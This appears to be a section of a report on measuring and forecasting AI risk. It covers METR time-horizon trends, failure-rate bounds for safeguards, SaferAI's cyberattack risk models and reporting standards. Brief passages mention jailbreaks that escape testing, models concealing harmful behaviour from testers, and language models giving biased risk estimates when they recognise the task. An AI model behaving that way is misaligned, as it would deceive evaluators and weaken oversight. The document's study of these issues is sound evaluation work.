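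METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evidence from public models on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Success on longer tasks that a computer can mark automatically may therefore be weak evidence of success on open-ended work of the same length.

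Figures from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from November, estimates how often agents completed real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

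In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. One common method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. Among models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points in the index, so forecasters use the index to estimate horizons for models METR has not measured. Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI, which he puts at 16 minutes after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools. For Google, where the tasks are about nine minutes long, the ratio is 41.

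Part of the gap comes from basing task times on people with different levels of expertise. According to Naam, METR knew that an expert in a particular field might finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people it timed. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, an argument affected by the choice of reliability. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two task bands, using each band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These values are rough because they extend two bands to shorter tasks, but the 16-minute figure is close to Naam's own. On OpenAI's work, progress looks fast at 50% reliability and slow at 80%. METR expects trends at different reliabilities to resemble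 each other, but it bases this on its own test suite, so a developer would need separate evidence to apply it to real work.

### Estimating rare failures

Some risk claims concern failures that testers hope never to see, such as a safeguard letting a dangerous request through. If each trial independently has the same chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When testing finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n (the "rule of three"), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

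After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If users made ten million similar requests, as many as 30,000 failures would be consistent with that result. The developer would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

This calculation applies only to use that resembles the test. Suppose 5% of real requests come from people using a jailbreak that the test left out, and the jailbreak works one time in five. The overall failure rate is then at least 1%, more than three times the bound. Another million trials of the original kind would lower the bound without revealing the problem.

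If n trials produce no failures but omit a share w of real use, the failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n + w, because the trials provide no information about that share. With 1,000 such trials and 5% of use untested, the bound is about 5.3%. A developer might estimate w from usage records, but before release it usually has none for the new model and must assume a value. Even an accurate average failure rate is of limited use for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who will repeat any method that works.

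The trials must also be independent. If a developer runs 20 prompts 50 times each, it has 1,000 results but perhaps only 20 independent ones, because a model may respond to a given prompt the same way every time. GPT-5, for example, consistently succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. In the worst case, the upper bound is then about 14%.

Finally, the bound holds only if testers notice every failure. If their grading catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles. When a model conceals harmful behaviour, testers may not know what share of it they catch.

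### Forecasting when a model will cross a threshold

Developers need to know roughly when a dangerous capability will arrive to prepare safeguards, and EU rules call for timelines and the assumptions behind them. The usual method is to plot past models' scores against release dates, fit a growth rate and extend the line to the threshold. If the horizon doubles every D days, growing from h to a threshold H takes D × log₂(H/h) days.

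In January 2026, METR gave different doubling times for different periods of its data. The table uses each one to forecast when the 50% horizon would reach an invented threshold of 167 hours, about one working month. Each forecast starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in early February 2026, so reaching the threshold takes 3.8 doublings.

| Data fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast date |
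|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 |

The choice of period moves the projected date by 13 months. Correcting the starting horizon by 20%, as METR did in March for some models, moves it by only about one month at the fastest rate and two months at the slowest. ErnestScribbler also found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human times, although he could not test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks. The January doubling times predate METR's correction, which would probably lengthen them slightly because it lowered the most recent horizons most.

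Fitting a trend over a longer period provides more data but gives weight to older models that were built differently. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models for Time Horizon 1.1, so a series going back to GPT-2 has to combine old and new estimates. A shorter period reflects current methods but has fewer models, and their scores fall among the longest tasks, which are the scarcest.

One way to choose is to see how earlier forecasts turned out. In March 2025, METR's original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months, but noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. At that rate, horizons would have grown about 2.4-fold in the next nine months, but METR later reported that they grew about sixfold. In Planned Obsolescence, a researcher who had since joined METR wrote that forecasts of software engineering ability made in mid-January 2026 for the whole year already seemed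 much too conservative a month later. These results favour the shorter periods, at least up to early 2026.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed-up to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

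The rate could also increase if AI speeds up AI research. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company did so because the data could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

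Evaluators must also choose the form of the growth curve. METR found that for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It has not used a curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling, so the past fit can't show when growth will end.

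Barnett and Thiergart add that forecasters must track everything that improves models, including training data, architecture and algorithms as well as total computing power. They think such tracking could be feasible if developers had to report honestly. They are more doubtful about the forecasts themselves, since in 2024 evaluators had no track record and might see few generations of models before a dangerous one.

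Even a correct growth rate predicts only when the measured quantity will reach a given level. Nobody has shown that a horizon of 167 hours, or any other length, is the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The forecast date also depends on the required reliability. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, requiring 80% success on month-long tasks instead of 50% would delay that date by about seven months at the fastest growth rate and 15 months at the slowest.

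A developer can rely less on long forecasts by testing often and keeping a safety margin below the threshold. The size of that margin still depends on the growth rate. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about fourfold, while one that doubles every 196 days almost doubles.

A report can also state when its extrapolation stops applying. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models spreading and operating without human control. It later extended that judgement to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) was on trend. METR specified that it had found no changes critical to risk in the model's architecture, training incentives, tools or access. Readers would therefore know that the earlier judgement did not cover a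 later model that differed in one of these ways.

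## Assumed values in risk models

To estimate how much harm to expect from an AI model, a developer needs more than a good forecast of its test scores. Someone must also supply the number of attackers, how often they would try and how much the model would help them. A risk model combines such values into an estimate of harm. In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for building risk models and applied it to cyberattacks.

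### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues describe each cyberattack by its actor, target and type, which gives 560 possible combinations in their example. They drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those that have been common in the past or in which they expect AI to help the attacker.

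Next, they break each scenario into factors. For deliberate misuse, the formula is

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is usually a product too. If an attack has k necessary steps, and pᵢ is the chance of completing step i once the earlier steps are done, the whole attack succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k. Small errors in these chances compound. With ten steps, raising each step's chance from 90% to 95% raises the overall chance from 35% to 60%.

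Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to match to a particular test, but a model that lists specific ways of getting into a network will miss some. An expert who instead estimates the overall chance of "getting into the network" can allow for every way of doing it.

In the third step, analysts estimate a baseline, meaning the value of each factor when attackers get little or no help from AI. They use crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and he might have missed an error that most people in his field share.

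### From a test score to a factor

The fourth step is to choose tests whose scores can indicate how much an AI system would help attackers. In the fifth, experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. For example, the researchers name a test task and ask the experts to suppose it is the hardest one the AI can complete more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group using that AI would be to develop a certain type of malware. They repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Anyone can then use a new model's test results to look up its estimated risk.

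Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numbers from experts. SaferAI uses a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make their own estimates, discuss the differences and then estimate again. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculates the yearly damage. The results form a distribution that shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much damage would vary from year to year.

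### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers used two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that the AI has to find, exploit or fix. The researchers compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could do every task in both tests.

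Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company by a group at the middle of five skill levels. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to provide up to 50 estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and then revise them in a second round.

Because this takes so much expert time, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios. They prompted it to answer as five different security specialists and averaged over the answers in the simulation. One human expert then checked for implausible values.

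| Input | Source | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on Cybench and BountyBench | Published test results | Measured, but only a proxy for attack ability |
| Attacks and damage without AI | Incident data, case studies and expert judgement | Partly measured |
| Effect of a given score on each factor | Nine experts for one scenario, a language model for eight | Assumed |
| Attackers' access to AI | The researchers assume that safeguards do not stop them | Assumed |
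| Defences | The researchers leave out new defences against AI-assisted attacks | Assumed |
| Relations between factors | The researchers leave out some, such as more attackers joining in when success is likelier | Assumed |
| Choice of scenarios | The researchers, advised by four cybersecurity experts | Assumed |

Even the partly measured baseline has large gaps. Calculating a success rate requires data on both failed and successful attacks, but attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

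The effect of a score on each factor is the most important assumed value, because it is the only connection between the tests and the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data links a benchmark score to a change in any of their factors. The link is especially weak for phishing, because neither test measures skill at deceiving people, which phishing depends on. Yet phishing showed the largest increase in estimated damage from the AI of October 2025.

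In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with that AI than without it. It was higher still with a system that could do every test task. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across all scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the best AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead attackers or get in their way. The researchers also found a statistical cause: the baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of extreme values, and the language model replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent reduction came from the change in the shape of the ranges.

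Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. This is reasonable when one scenario has a much larger increase than another. However, the problem with narrow ranges affects some scenarios more than others, so it can distort comparisons too.

The results are also out of date. Epoch AI found that leading models are now near the maximum on many early cyber tests. A developer assessing a model in late 2026 would therefore probably have to use estimates from near the top of Cybench and BountyBench, where the experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers.

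### Where people and language models disagreed

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

The experts also varied in how well their stated confidence reflected their disagreement with the group. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. The researchers measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. The results ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

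For the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare the language model's estimates with the experts'. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such errors grow when the factors are multiplied. If three factors were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of about 37. The experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The researchers accept that their results for the other scenarios may therefore be systematically too low. The comparison cannot show whether the experts or the model were closer to the truth, since nobody knows the real values.

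Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-wrote the original study. The models' estimates were again close to the experts' for probabilities and differed more for quantities. But this time Opus 4.1 estimated larger increases than the experts did at high levels of AI ability, so language models do not always estimate lower than experts.

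The models' written reasoning showed the cause of one disagreement. The briefing gave two baseline figures for ransom payments: 30% of victims pay, and the amount they pay is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

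The wrong starting value was 70% too low, an error as large as the biggest gap in the original study. The same misreading might explain part of that gap, although the original study used a different language model.

The episode shows that researchers who use language models as simulated experts can read their reasoning, correct the question and repeat the study cheaply. It also shows that agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence, because they all run on the same language model and can misunderstand a question in the same way. In the first round, changing the simulated expert's background moved estimates by 2.4 percentage points on average, while changing the underlying language model moved them by 4.8. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's answers, the effect of background fell to 0.5 points, but the effect of the language model was still 4.4. Lorenz and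 Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by first-round differences and by disagreement between language models.

To check accuracy, the researchers also asked GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 to predict AI systems' scores on three cyber benchmarks, given the scores of other systems. The predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, which suggests that the models used relevant knowledge and not just the pattern of numbers.

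However, predicting a score from similar scores is easier than predicting how criminals will behave. The ranges the language models gave as plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error was for a system that scored higher than any other the language models had been shown. Risk models often require this kind of prediction because they must cover AI systems more capable than any that exist.

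*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) raises a further objection, that using language models to supply the estimates is circular because they are built in the same way as the systems under assessment. As models become more capable, they might recognise that they are helping to assess AI risk and give biased answers. The paper does not reject language models as estimators, partly because few people know both AI and the relevant field, but it calls for human oversight and more validation. It drew on a workshop with 22 experts, and several SaferAI researchers co-wrote it.

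Such validation will be harder for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests using SaferAI's method for biological risks, but notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data, while no comparable record of biological attacks exists. Experts would have to estimate the success of attacks that have never happened. They would also need to come from several fields, including biological weapons and biodefence.

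### Finding the value that would change a decision

Some of this uncertainty will remain, but a developer can use sensitivity analysis to find out which assumed values matter to the decision. The developer varies an input over its plausible range to see how much the conclusion changes. The input value at which the decision would change is called the switching value.

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that 60 actors each make six attempts a year, 8% of attempts succeed and each success causes $250,000 of damage. The expected damage is

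60 × 6 × 0.08 × $250,000 = $7.2 million a year

The developer has decided not to release the model if expected damage exceeds $10 million, so it would release the model at $7.2 million. But the success rate is an assumed value, and the experts consider anything from 5% to 15% plausible. Expected damage is $4.5 million at 5% and $13.5 million at 15%. If every attempt succeeded, the damage would be $90 million, so the decision changes at a success rate of about 11% ($10 million divided by $90 million). This switching value is well inside the plausible range.

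The same calculation works for the other factors:

| Factor | Best estimate | Plausible range | Yearly damage over that range | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 60 | 40 to 80 | $4.8 million to $9.6 million | About 83 |
| Attempts per actor | 6 | 5 to 8 | $6.0 million to $9.6 million | About 8.3 |
| Success rate | 8% | 5% to 15% | $4.5 million to $13.5 million | About 11% |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $150,000 to $400,000 | $4.3 million to $11.5 million | About $347,000 |

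Because the formula multiplies its factors, a 39% rise in any one of them would bring the result to the limit. In this example, such a rise is plausible for the success rate and the damage but not for the number of actors or the number of attempts, so only the first two could change the decision on their own. The developer would therefore learn most from better evidence on those two.

The switching value also simplifies review, because reviewers only need to judge whether the success rate could be above 11%. They do not have to agree on whether it is 7% or 9%, since both lead to the same decision. If a reviewer thinks a rate above 11% is a real possibility, the developer can look for more evidence, add safeguards or explain why it accepts the risk.

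### What a sensitivity analysis misses

Changing one factor at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. If all four factors in the example are 10% higher than the best estimates, the damage is $10.5 million, though none is near its own switching value.

Some factors are likely to rise together. For instance, more criminals may try attacks if attacks succeed more often. If the number of actors grows in proportion to the success rate, the limit is then reached at a success rate of about 9.4%, because each increase in the success rate also increases the number of actors. Murray and colleagues say their method does not yet measure this relationship. They do capture some of the connections within an attack by making the probability of each step depend on the previous step and on the AI's test score.

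Errors in the estimates can be related too, even when the factors themselves are not. Suppose each factor in the example has a 90% chance of being between half and double its best estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The next table compares independent errors with errors that all go in the same direction and by the same proportion.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
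|---|---|---|
| 90% range for yearly damage | $1.8 million to $29 million | $0.45 million to $115 million |
| Average yearly damage | $10.3 million | About $30 million |
| Chance that damage exceeds $50 million | About 1% | About 12% |

The best guesses multiply to $7.2 million in both columns, but the average is above the $10 million limit even when the errors are independent. High values raise the average more than low values reduce it. A report that presents the product of best guesses as "expected damage" may therefore give too low a figure.

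SaferAI's simulation allows for some shared error. It takes all the values in a run from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces consistently high results. It cannot allow for a mistake that all the experts make. Explicitly modelling the relationship between each pair of factors would take a lot of work, since five factors form ten pairs and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume the factors are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified".

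Weak elicitation of a model's capabilities is an important source of shared error, because a test score that is too low can lower every factor that depends on it. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of weak elicitation would outweigh any other input if they included it in their risk models. Their current results assume that the test scores are accurate.

The estimate can also be wrong because the formula leaves out a source of harm. If the developer in the example has overlooked a different kind of attack that would cause $3 million of damage a year, the true total is $10.2 million. Changing the four factors would not reveal this omission. Analysts can add a "leak" term for routes to success that they have not modelled. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they have not included every route.

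Rare disasters are also easy to miss. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that causes $1 billion of damage adds $10 million to the expected yearly damage, more than all the ordinary attacks in the example. Yet such an attack would probably not appear in several decades of incident data. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately, because their experts estimate averages and find it hard to allow for extremes. A decision-maker may also care more about the chance of a disaster than about the average damage.

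Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods give a lower bound on risk because they leave out scenarios. This is only partly true of SaferAI's cyber models. They leave out many attacks, which makes the total too low, but they also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond, which may make it too high. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so an estimate below a limit is poor evidence that the total risk is below it.

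### The dispute over uncertain numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make disagreements precise, although these problems might lead a developer to publish only a label such as "low" or "moderate". Two experts may both say that AI "significantly" increases the risk of ransomware when one means a 20% increase and the other a tenfold increase. If each gives a value for every factor, they may find that they agree about the success rate and disagree only about how many new attackers AI would attract. They can then look for evidence on the number of attackers.

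Numerical predictions can also be checked against later data. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent statistics show no change, its developers have to revise it. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI can do every task in BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. Even then, it would be hard to prove that AI caused it, because AI systems, criminal methods and defences all change at the same time. The researchers would also like to publish predictions ahead of uplift studies, in which a comparison group makes the effect of AI easier to isolate.

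The main argument against publishing is false precision: a number looks more reliable than the evidence behind it. Readers may remember "$7.2 million" and forget the range or the warning. Jackson and colleagues add that more detail can make this worse. A risk model with dozens of steps looks thorough, but if experts are guessing most of the values, the result may depend heavily on a few poor guesses. A simpler model may be more stable and easier to check.

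Publishing a range instead of a single figure helps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that probability distributions prevent the false precision of point estimates. It proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, to judge whether a cyber risk has crossed a limit. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but the newer proposal includes defences, which requires more values. A yes-or-no event that depends on five other yes-or-no events needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of their outcomes.

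Ranges can also be falsely precise, so they only partly solve the problem. The language models in Lorenz and Fritz's study gave ranges that often missed the true score. In the SaferAI study, narrow ranges made AI appear to reduce some risks. A range is informative only if there is reason to think the truth usually falls inside ranges produced the same way.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to check because the events that would test them are the ones everybody wants to prevent. For now, researchers can check parts of a risk model against data or test whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges risk models by whether their assumptions are transparent, whether they fit real data and whether analysts have tested their sensitivity. A transparent and stable model can still be wrong, but readers can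 at least see which assumptions to challenge.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models with different structures. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which of two safeguards reduces it more. That shared answer would be useful for choosing between the safeguards, provided the models do not share faulty data or experts.

How accurate a number must be depends on its use. Deciding where to spend a security budget requires only a rough ranking of risks, but showing that a model is safe enough to release requires confidence that the total risk, including from scenarios nobody modelled, is below a limit. EU rules ask developers to estimate such risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are.

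## What reports should state about unmeasured inputs, and what they do state

Experts disagree about how to estimate the risks of AI models, but readers can judge an estimate only if the developer tells them what went into it. For an unmeasured input, a report may give anything from a brief mention to a full account of where the value came from and how much the estimate depends on it.

### Six levels of disclosure

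The levels below are ordered from least to most informative. An input reaches a level only if the report also provides everything in the rows above it.

| Level | What the report states | What a reader can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Which input nobody measured, the value used, and which claim relies on it | Notice that the claim rests on something other than direct measurement |
| Source | Who supplied the value, when, and from what data | Look for bias, old data or a conflict of interest |
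| Justification | Why the developer did not measure the input directly, and why this value is a reasonable substitute | Challenge the reasoning |
| Range | How far the true value could plausibly be from the one used | Judge whether the value is precise enough |
| Effect | How the conclusion changes over that range, including the switching value | See whether the doubt matters to the decision |
| Overturning condition | What finding or change would make the developer withdraw the conclusion | Tell later whether the conclusion still holds |

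The contents of each row depend on the kind of input. A developer that uses a proxy measurement to rule out a dangerous capability has to argue that any dangerous model would pass the test. For an extrapolated value, the developer has to explain why the pattern should continue, and the condition that would overturn the value is a change in whatever drives the pattern. METR gave a condition of this kind for its judgement about GPT-5's successors. For an assumed value, the source is especially important because the number isn't based on a measurement.

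In many reports, developers express their doubts in a general paragraph on limitations, such as "Our tests may not reflect real-world conditions, and some estimates rely on expert judgement." This does not reach even the first level, because it would be true of almost any report and does not identify which estimates rely on judgement or which claims would fail if the experts were wrong. Readers cannot trace the source of an input or calculate its effect if they cannot identify it. A longer list of limitations has the same weakness unless the developer ties each item to a claim. A general warning is also safe for the developer, because later evidence cannot contradict it as it could a stated range. An overturning condition commits the developer to act if evidence does contradict the range.

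### A model entry

In the invented cyberattack example, the developer assumed that 8% of attempted attacks succeed and estimated yearly damage of $7.2 million, below the limit of $10 million. A complete entry for that success rate, with further invented details, could read as follows.

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | The chance that an attempted attack succeeds when the attacker uses the model. This is an assumed value of 8%. The estimate of yearly damage, and therefore the decision to release the model, relies on it. |
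| Source | Seven outside security specialists, paid by the developer, gave best guesses of 5%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 12% and 15% in May. The developer used the median. The specialists had seen the model's scores on two cyber tests and a success rate of 6% without AI, which came from incident reports. |
| Justification | Attacking real companies without their consent would be illegal, and investigators have linked too few attacks to AI to calculate a rate. Most of the specialists expected the model to speed up the writing of malware but to help little with avoiding detection. The 6% figure could be wrong in either direction, because incident reports miss many failed attempts and some successful attacks. |
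| Range | 5% to 15%, the lowest and highest best guesses. Nobody has checked these specialists' earlier forecasts, so the true rate could be outside the range. |
| Effect | If the other factors stay the same, yearly damage is between $4.5 million and $13.5 million. The decision changes at a success rate of about 11%, or about 9.4% if the number of attackers grows in proportion to the success rate. Two of the seven specialists are above both values. |
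| Overturning condition | The developer will withdraw the conclusion and repeat the estimate if the model breaks into a defended test network in more than one run in ten, or if a new version scores higher on either cyber test than the version the specialists considered. It will repeat the estimate after six months in any case. |

This short entry shows that the developer sided with five specialists against two in deciding to release the model, which a median of 8% would have hidden. The entry does not settle whether the developer may side with the majority, but it lets a reviewer ask what the two specialists expect the model to do that the other five do not.

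No developer could write such an entry for every input in a large risk model, but sensitivity analysis shows which inputs need one. In the example, the damage per successful attack also has a switching value inside its plausible range, so it needs a full entry too. The entries for the number of attackers and the number of attempts could be shorter, but they should still include a range, because small errors in several factors can together push the damage over the limit.

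### Three proposals for better reporting

Three proposals partly address what reports should state about unmeasured inputs. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement or one point for meeting the fuller one.

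*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template for reporting audits of AI systems. Its three principles, justifications, assumptions and limitations, apply throughout the audit. Auditors using it also report six features: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

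The Canadian guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from ISED, the federal department responsible for innovation. It is one of a series of posts by members of an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI.

| Level | STREAM | Audit cards | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The capability tested, the threat it relates to, and major limits on the test's relevance | The premises behind the design and analysis | The purpose, the context of use and caveats |
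| Source | Who wrote the answer key, graded the answers and provided the human comparison | Who the auditors are, and what access, time and money they had | How the dataset was made, and the evaluator's ties to the developer |
| Justification | Why the test is a suitable measure of the capability | Arguments for the methods, the metrics and the interpretation | Why the metrics and methods fit the purpose |
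| Range | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs | No separate item | A confidence interval for almost every evaluation |
| Effect | Which scores would indicate that the capability is present or absent | How to interpret the scores | Where the results may not generalise |
| Overturning condition | What would falsify the conclusion | What would make the evaluation obsolete | None |

STREAM is the most specific about proxies. For full marks, a developer must explain why a test is a suitable measure of the dangerous capability, give the score ranges that would count as evidence for or against the capability, and disclose whether it chose those ranges before running the test. STREAM illustrates this with an invented multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because answering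 the questions is probably much easier than helping with laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for further tests. The example also includes the caveat that about 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would probably not use.

STREAM also covers cases where the developer tests only a different version of the model from the one it releases, such as an early version. The developer must then estimate how much the two versions' capabilities differ, although a brief description is acceptable because no established method exists. Under another criterion, the report should include notable disagreements over what the results mean. In the invented cyber example, this would include the two specialists' dissent.

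Audit cards require more disclosure of assumptions. Auditors must state what they assume about the threat, about what counts as good performance, and about how the test relates to real outcomes. They also state obsolescence criteria, which are changes after which readers should no longer rely on the evaluation, such as substantial further training or a new context of use.

The Canadian guidance is less detailed but applies to any evaluator. ISED says reports should give readers enough information to judge whether a test measures what it is claimed to measure and whether its conditions match the intended use. It also explains that a score alone is not enough. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so it may be no better or worse than one that answers 87.

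That interval accounts only for how much the score would vary with a different set of similar questions, not for the possibility that such questions are a poor guide to laboratory work. None of the three proposals explicitly requires a range for the link between the proxy and the harm, which is often much more uncertain than the score, and none requires a switching value.

All three also concern evaluations more than complete risk models. STREAM requires a developer to describe the type of attacker, but not to explain how many attackers it assumes or how often they would try. A report could therefore score full marks even if its risk estimate depends heavily on an unexplained number. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can comply even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it gives outside reviewers enough information to find the flaws.

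### What surveys of reports found

Staufer and colleagues used their template to score 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points per item for how thoroughly it covered that item, regardless of the evaluation's quality.

| Item | Comprehensive | Minimal | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 4 | 14 | 2 |
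| Assumptions | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Limitations | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Assumptions did worst of the three, even though Staufer and colleagues counted the reporting of assumptions as a central argument in 23 of the 25 earlier works they reviewed. Reports typically discussed limitations in general terms, without connecting them to particular choices of method. A 2024 OpenAI system card, for instance, mostly discussed limits on what the company could test, such as classified information, rather than weaknesses in how it tested. A report on Aya, a multilingual model, was much more specific about its prompts, its tools and how far its results carried over between languages.

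None of the 20 reports gave criteria for when its results would become obsolete. Only seven specified the auditors' resources, such as computing power, time and level of access to the model. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model scored low because of its own limits or because the auditors had too few resources.

Developers and auditors had few outside rules on what to report. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only seven called for reporting assumptions, and only two called for reporting access and resources.

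The survey predates the current generation of reports, and its three-point scale cannot distinguish a good account of one assumption from a brief mention of many. No comparable survey has used STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues tried its scoring on several existing reports, and five people applied a near-final version to two recent ones, but these trials were meant to make the wording clear and the scores consistent.

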